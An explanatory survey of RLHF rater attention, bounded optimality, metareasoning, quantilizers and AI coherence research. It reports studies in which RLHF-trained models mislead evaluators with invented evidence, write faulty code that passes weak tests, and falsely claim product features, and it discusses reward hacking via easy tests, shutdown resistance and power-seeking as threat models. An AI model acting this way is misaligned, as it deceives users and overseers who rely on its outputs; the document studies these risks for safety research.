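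Uneven attention can make the Bradley–Terry model rank answers wrongly even when most raters judge each pair correctly. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. A might be a long answer whose merits take work to check, while B and C are short and C has an obvious gap.

| Pair | True difference | Attention (β) | Log-odds | Better answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
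| A and C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

No set of Bradley–Terry scores fits these results exactly. If A is 0.1 above B and B is 0.5 above C, then A must be 0.6 above C and should beat it 64.6% of the time, but it wins only 52.5%. When raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting scores rank the answers by their total wins. With one comparison per pair, A's expected wins are 0.525 + 0.525 = 1.050 and B's are 0.475 + 0.622 = 1.097. B comes first because raters can easily see its advantage over C. More votes only make the wrong ranking more certain, and a language model trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B.

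Developers might not notice when inattentive raters mislabel data. Wu trained reward models on data with some of the labels swapped. In the smaller model, randomly swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. Yet with 30% swapped, the model still picked the preferred answer more than 61% of the time. The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% with the least clear preferences nearly destroyed it.

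### Evidence from votes and response times

Xing looked for traces of uneven attention in Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from two language models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs reduced the data from 57,477 votes to 15,001, covering 74 pairs of models. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, measured by squared size. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, chance would leave 2.5% unexplained on average, and a share as large as 4.2% would occur less than 1% of the time.

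The misfit is real but small, and limited attention is only one possible cause. The votes combine many questions and many voters, so a model that is good at code and bad at poetry could produce the same pattern even if every voter paid full attention. The result also becomes only borderline statistically significant when ties are counted as half a win for each side.

A second dataset shows that response times carry information that votes leave out. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference, and some participants were six times as sensitive to it as others. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people took an average of 2.2 seconds for ties and 1.4 seconds for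 the largest differences.

Xing therefore recommends recording how long raters take. Response times might help distinguish a close pair from a hidden flaw, but the bar task did not test this directly because nothing about the bars was hidden. A rater who never suspects a wrong dose may answer quickly and confidently.

### When training exploits what raters miss

When raters miss a flaw in an answer, the reward model penalizes it little or not at all. Training then does not discourage the flaw, and may favor answers that hide their flaws well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this. In the study, 35 evaluators judged answers to questions about long stories, with three minutes for each, and 10 students judged computer programs, with ten minutes for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer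 came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, though its correctness barely changed. Models that answered questions about stories learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. For programming, the reward simulated the students' testing, which typically consisted of only two or three simple tests. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed the students' tests and were harder to read.

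The story results are weaker than they look. The reward models never saw the story, and the model in training usually saw too little of it to work out the answer, so persuasion was almost the only way to score well. When other researchers gave both models the full story in one of the two experiments, using a newer language model and different prompts, accuracy rose above 70% and the effect disappeared in training. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators or rerun the programming experiment, where the training setup cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. The programming result is therefore better evidence, though it comes from one small model and ten students.

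*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated shop, where customers must ask a chatbot about the products. It compared a chatbot trained on ratings given right after the conversation with one trained on ratings given after the rater learned whether the purchase met the customer's needs. Another language model played the raters during training, but 200 people took part in the final test. Right after the conversation, they rated the two chatbots almost equally, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they knew the outcome, 64% of the first chatbot's customers regretted their decision, compared with 23% of the second's.

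A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), examined what such a chatbot told customers. When its information showed that a product lacked the desired feature, the chatbot claimed that the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% afterwards. Its internal estimates of the truth worsened much less than its reporting of them did.

### Giving less weight to biased judgments

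One remedy is to let β vary with the reliability of each judgment. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, put β back into the Bradley–Terry formula and had an AI judge estimate the probability *D* that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(θ − *D*)))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how sharply it falls. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a choice with *D* = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and one with *D* = 0.8 gets 0.05. At 0.05 the model expects a nearly even split for any ordinary score gap, so the choice hardly affects the scores. The judge looks at the chosen answer, not just the question, so a rater who avoids a well-known trap keeps full weight.

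Horter and colleagues tested this on a set of about 29,000 questions designed to provoke biases, with training labels that favored the biased answer three times out of four. After training, the language model gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4%. Training with a fixed β instead reduced the rate to about 1.8%. Changing the fixed value did not help, because any constant β still ranks the more popular biased answer higher.

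The researchers generated the biased labels themselves, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work on the mixture of errors real raters make. The gain also depended on how accurately the judge identified each bias. For the 21 biases it identified with more than 85% accuracy, the unbiased answer became over 80 percentage points more common than with fixed β, but for the four where it was close to guessing, the gain was at most one point. Someone must also decide what counts as a bias. The researchers had an answer key for these questions and used some of it to tune the method and correct the judge. Questions of taste or values have no such key, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they prefer risks being paternalistic.

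*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also uses information about the evaluator, but gives it to the language model. Labels indicate how strict an evaluator the model should expect, and when the model is used, it gets the label for a strict evaluator. On average, this cut how often the model wrongly agreed from 47.9% to 21.6%, but in three of the nine training runs the model kept its original habit of agreeing.

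### Making answers easier to judge

Lowering β can stop a poor judgment from doing harm, but it cannot supply the information the rater missed. Xing argues that assistance is valuable when it raises attention on the comparisons that matter. If an assistant in the three-answer example pointed out what is wrong with C and raised attention on the pair A and C from 0.05 to 0.25, A would beat C 62.2% of the time. A's expected total would rise to 1.147 wins, and Bradley–Terry would correctly rank it above B.

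An AI system can also choose proposals that people are able to evaluate. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model a person who accepts or rejects suggested changes to a piece of work. The probability of acceptance rises with the value of the change minus the burden of checking it. In one illustration, a change of size *d* adds *d* units of value but has a checking burden of *d*²/2. The person accepts a change of size 1 about 62% of the time and one of size 4 only about 2% of the time, although the larger change is worth more.

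An assistant can learn from a rejected proposal. With these numbers, it would learn most about how quickly checking becomes a burden by proposing a change of size 3, even though the person would accept it only 18% of the time. An assistant that planned for this did better in simulations than one that ignored the burden when checking was the main obstacle. But the simulated people followed Zhu and colleagues' own model, so the method still needs to be tested with real people.

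People can judge poorly even with an AI's help. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 2,452 volunteers judged whether a person or an AI had written each text, with an AI-generated explanation beside it. Before the researchers optimized the explanations, the volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing.

People may also prefer less effective help. *It Matters How You Say It* (2026) compared several styles of AI advice for evaluating information. The most popular style brought no significant gain in accuracy, while a style that guided people through the reasoning brought large gains but ranked third in preference. Training an evaluation assistant on its users' ratings could therefore produce one that raters enjoy using but that doesn't help them find hidden flaws.

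## Building agents with limited computation or limited optimization

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) lists both compute and permissions among the bounds on any AI agent, but they raise different problems. Every machine has limited computation, so its designers try to get the best behavior out of the machine they have. A chess computer, for example, stops examining moves because its clock is running. When designers impose limits for safety, such as forbidding a warehouse robot to go through a door, they give up some of what the machine could do.

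### The best program for a given machine

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) proposed a standard for machines with limited computation. No machine in a complicated world can be perfectly rational, always taking the action with the highest expected utility, because working out that action takes time. AI researchers had often settled for programs that would eventually find the right action, but a chess program of this kind can take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

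Russell and Subramanian therefore judge programs instead of actions. Let *L* be the set of programs that machine *M* can run, and let *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*) be the expected utility that program *l* earns when *M* runs it in a class of environments *E*. The bounded-optimal program is

*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all *l* in *L*

Bounded optimality means running the best program that the agent's hardware can run. If the set of such programs is finite, one of them must be at least as good as all the others, even if none can be perfectly rational.

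One of their examples is a mail-sorting machine. Suppose, using invented figures, that a belt delivers one letter per second. A careful program reads 99% of addresses correctly but needs 1.5 seconds for each, so it misses every third letter and sorts 66% of the mail correctly. A hasty program reads 90% correctly in 0.8 seconds each, so it keeps up with the belt and sorts 90% correctly. The hasty program is better for this machine, even though it makes more mistakes on the letters it reads. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program also keeps up and sorts 99% correctly.

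Satisficing, Simon's rule of taking the first option that is good enough, is one program among many by this standard. Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing real decision-makers but object that it gave designers no general method. Designers could calculate the best aspiration level, the threshold for "good enough", for some problems, but they could not ask whether a different kind of program would do better.

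### Deciding when to stop thinking

Metareasoning is deciding which computations to perform and when to stop thinking and act. Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 14 or 2, with equal probability. B is worth 8 on average, so an agent that must choose at once takes A and gets 10. If the agent first works out what B is worth, it takes B if the value is 14 and A if it is 2. It then gets ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12 on average, so working out B's value first is worthwhile only if the time and resources this uses are worth less than 2.

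*Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) defines the value of a computation this way, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of deliberating. A computation that cannot change the decision has no value. If B could only be worth 9 or 2, the agent would take A either way, so it should not bother to find out which.

Deciding how long to think also takes computation, which is the regress that Todd and Gigerenzer objected to. In practice, designers avoid solving this second problem exactly. Many chess programs use simple rules to limit how far ahead they look. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and improves it until it is interrupted. Designers can also do the demanding analysis in advance and give the agent a quick way to estimate the value of each computation, much as evolution may have done for people. Bounded optimality allows for all of these methods because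 it applies to the whole program, including the part that decides when to stop, so the best program can have a crude stopping rule that sometimes stops at the wrong moment.

*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same trade-off to moral decisions. It proposes that an AI system should ideally act on the agreement that everyone affected would reach by bargaining. Finding that agreement usually takes too much time and computation, so the system would use a less demanding procedure, such as following a rule or simulating the negotiation. It would choose the procedure with the highest expected mutual benefit, minus a penalty for the resources used. The same regress arises here, because the system must first recognize that a case is unusual to predict that the usual rule will handle it badly.

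### Language models that choose how long to reason

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and generating each token (a word or piece of a word) takes computation. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each answer to a math problem by choosing one of three modes: NoThink, Short or Long. The reward for a correct NoThink answer started highest but fell fastest with length, while the reward for a correct Long answer was the same at any length. Among correct answers, NoThink therefore earned the highest reward up to about 800 tokens, Short from there to about 3,000, and Long beyond that.

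On 500 competition problems it had not seen in training, the model answered 78.2% correctly and used 41% fewer tokens than the original model, which answered 79.6% correctly. It mostly chose the brief modes for easy problems. It used 76% fewer tokens on grade-school problems but only 12% fewer on a much harder competition. An earlier attempt with two modes failed on Countdown, a number puzzle, where the model settled on a single mode every time. Longer reasoning didn't solve any more of those puzzles, so the model had nothing to learn about when to use it.

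*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) leaves the reasoning model unchanged and trains a second model to supervise it. At paragraph breaks, this controller lets the reasoner continue or tells it to be brief, skip ahead or conclude. Across seven benchmarks, the controller raised one model's average accuracy by 4.7 percentage points and shortened its output by 53.3%. Accuracy can rise because models sometimes abandon a correct answer when they keep reasoning. With a larger model, accuracy on four benchmarks stayed about the same, at 62.1% compared with 62.3%, and output fell by 45.6%. These figures exclude the computation the controller uses to read the reasoning, so the total saving in computation is smaller.

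Both methods handle one problem at a time. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on exams whose questions shared one token budget but had different point values. The models mostly worked through the questions in order. On 20-question exams, the correlation between a question's position and the effort it received averaged −0.48, while that between its point value and effort was only 0.11. The five open-weight models did substantial work on just 40% of the questions. When prompted to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it toward the questions worth more points.

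Giving an agent a separate step for deciding what to work on can improve its performance. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that such an agent did better in every matched comparison at the paper's main budget settings, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. On long tasks, though, the regress returns because the decision "becomes work in its own right".

### Uncertainty about logic and about oneself

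Savage's bet on a remote digit of π raises a problem for probability theory. The digit follows from things the bettor already knows, so the usual laws require a probability of 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine. Someone who has not done the calculation would more sensibly give each digit a probability of 1/10. Such uncertainty about what follows from one's own knowledge is called logical uncertainty. Metareasoning depends on it, because an agent already certain of a computation's result would have no reason to run it.

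In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them over time. It treats the probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. No trader using a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount. If such traders can find no pattern in the digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents for digits too far out to compute in time, because otherwise a trader could keep profiting from the error.

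The algorithm is far too slow to use because it has to simulate a growing collection of traders and find prices that none of them can exploit. The guarantee also applies only in the long run, so the probabilities may be poor at any particular moment.

Another limit arises because the agent is part of the world it models. A complete model of a warehouse would include the current contents of its robot's memory, so that memory would have to hold a full copy of itself as well as a description of everything else in the building. The robot can only use a simplified model, which means the true description of its world is not among the hypotheses it considers. Standard proofs that a learner will find the truth require that description to be included. Researchers call this subject embedded agency.

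### Making an agent optimize less

A designer who worries that an AI system will pursue a flawed goal too hard might tell it to satisfice. An agent that must find any plan that produces at least 100 paperclips could buy a box of them, but it could also seize a factory and make a billion, and the rule does not favor either plan. A person would probably think of the box first, but a machine may search in a different order. Requiring the plan to be almost certain to succeed makes the problem worse, because a box might get lost and a guarded factory is more reliable.

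SITAlign, which Chehade and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies a related method while a language model is generating an answer. It maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. Designers therefore don't have to decide how much harmlessness to trade for helpfulness, much as Simon's job-seeker has separate thresholds for salary and climate. But because the method still maximizes the helpfulness score, it can favor answers which that score overrates, and the threshold protects people only from harms that lower the harmlessness score.

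A quantilizer is an agent that picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions, not the single best action. The trusted distribution might describe what a careful person would do. The agent ranks its actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q*, and samples from those in proportion to their original probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a formula for this rule under which no action becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. The same holds for any group of actions:

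P(harm under the quantilizer) ≤ P(harm under the trusted distribution) / *q*

Suppose 100 of a million actions drawn from the trusted distribution are harmful. The top 1% contains 10,000 actions, so even if all 100 harmful actions score well enough to be included, the chance of picking one at random is 1%. This limit holds even if the designer does not know which actions are harmful. Sampling from the top 0.1% raises the limit to 10%, and sampling from the top 0.01% raises it to 100%.

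The guarantee is only as good as the trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where such distributions come from. Human behavior is an imperfect source because it contains few examples of actions better than people can manage, and nobody can easily check that harmful ones are as rare as 1 in 10,000. Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If an agent makes 100 independent choices with a 1% chance of harm each, the chance of at least one harmful choice is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Drawing 100 actions directly from the trusted distribution would carry a risk of only about 1%.

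Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that making agents optimize less is worth the lost performance, because doing so weakens all of their planning. It is more favorable to limiting how far ahead training rewards agents for planning. For example, a model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn from ordinary training to write easy tests so that its program will pass. If the reward for the tests depends only on whether an overseer approves of them, the model gets no extra reward for making the next step easier. This restriction targets a particular kind of cheating, so it may reduce performance less than a general limit on optimization.

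### Will advanced AI maximize expected utility?

Many arguments about AI risk assume that an advanced system will maximize expected utility. Such a system could find resources useful for almost any goal, and would have a reason to resist shutdown if it couldn't achieve its goal once it was off.

The usual argument for this assumption is that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose money. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays €1 for every swap it prefers. Starting with C, it pays for B, then for A, then for C again, which leaves it with what it had at the start and €3 poorer. Its designers, its competitors and the agent itself all have reasons to remove such inconsistencies. Once its preferences meet the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it chooses as if maximizing expected utility.

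For an agent with limited computation, however, removing every inconsistency may take more computation than the avoided losses justify. Among 500 outcomes there are more than 20 million groups of three that could form a cycle, and most will never lead to a losing trade, so the best program for a given machine may leave those cycles in place. The theorem also applies only to agents that can rank any two options. An agent with gaps in its ranking can still protect itself by refusing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. As Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their greedy planner, every behavior fits some reward function, so calling an agent a maximizer predicts little without specifying what it maximizes.

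In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 language models for coherent preferences by making them choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups of three outcomes formed a cycle (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), compared with 25% for random preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option over 60% of the time.

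This is good evidence that the models' stated preferences have a consistent order. It is weaker evidence that they act as maximizers, since even the largest models often failed to name their favorite option. The larger models also fit hyperbolic discounting better, the pattern that makes people change their minds as a temptation gets closer. An agent that plans consistently over time would not discount this way.

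Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how models fail. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, generally taking at least 30 samples for each. They divided each model's error into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is not:

error = bias² + variance

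Their measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. Suppose a model's code passes a software test in 27 of 30 attempts. Counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.1² = 0.01, and the variance is 0.09, so incoherence is 90%. If the code passes only 3 times, the error is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.81, and the variance is still 0.09, so incoherence is 10%. The model that fails less often is more incoherent by this measure because variance makes up a larger share of its error.

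Incoherence rose with the length of reasoning on every task. Among attempts at the same question, it was higher in the longer ones, although accuracy was similar. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimization procedure. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

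*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link with reasoning length, which is that a long chain of reasoning may justify more of the possible answers than a short one, whatever model produces it. In a reply to another critical essay, *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured and that they had overstated some implications for alignment.

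The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues combined repeated answers to each question, which averages out much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A Boltzmann-rational agent would fit both descriptions, since it has consistent values but its choices vary from one occasion to the next. Neither study shows that advanced AI will be a perfect maximizer or rules out an agent that pursues stable goals imperfectly.

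*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) also reports that models fell short of the best achievable score on the values researchers had trained them to follow. Longer reasoning reduced the gap, but with diminishing returns.

### The risk from a capable but incoherent agent

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for badly specified training objectives, which they could not test because their tasks had clear correct answers. When training rewards the wrong thing, they expect bias to dominate as models become more capable. Training on human ratings can create this problem, because raters who miss the same flaw produce a systematic error in the reward.

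Random errors are also easier to correct on an exam than when an agent acts in the world. Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, but averaging cannot undo a payment the agent has already sent or restore a database it has already deleted.

Incoherence makes long harmful plans less likely to succeed. If an agent has a 90% chance of staying on course at each step and never recovers from a lapse, it will complete a 20-step plan only 12% of the time. But if 1,000 copies try independently, about 120 will finish. An agent can also use some of its ability to notice and correct its lapses. As one commenter on the second critical essay argued, an agent can permanently disempower a more coherent rival if its advantage in intelligence is large enough.
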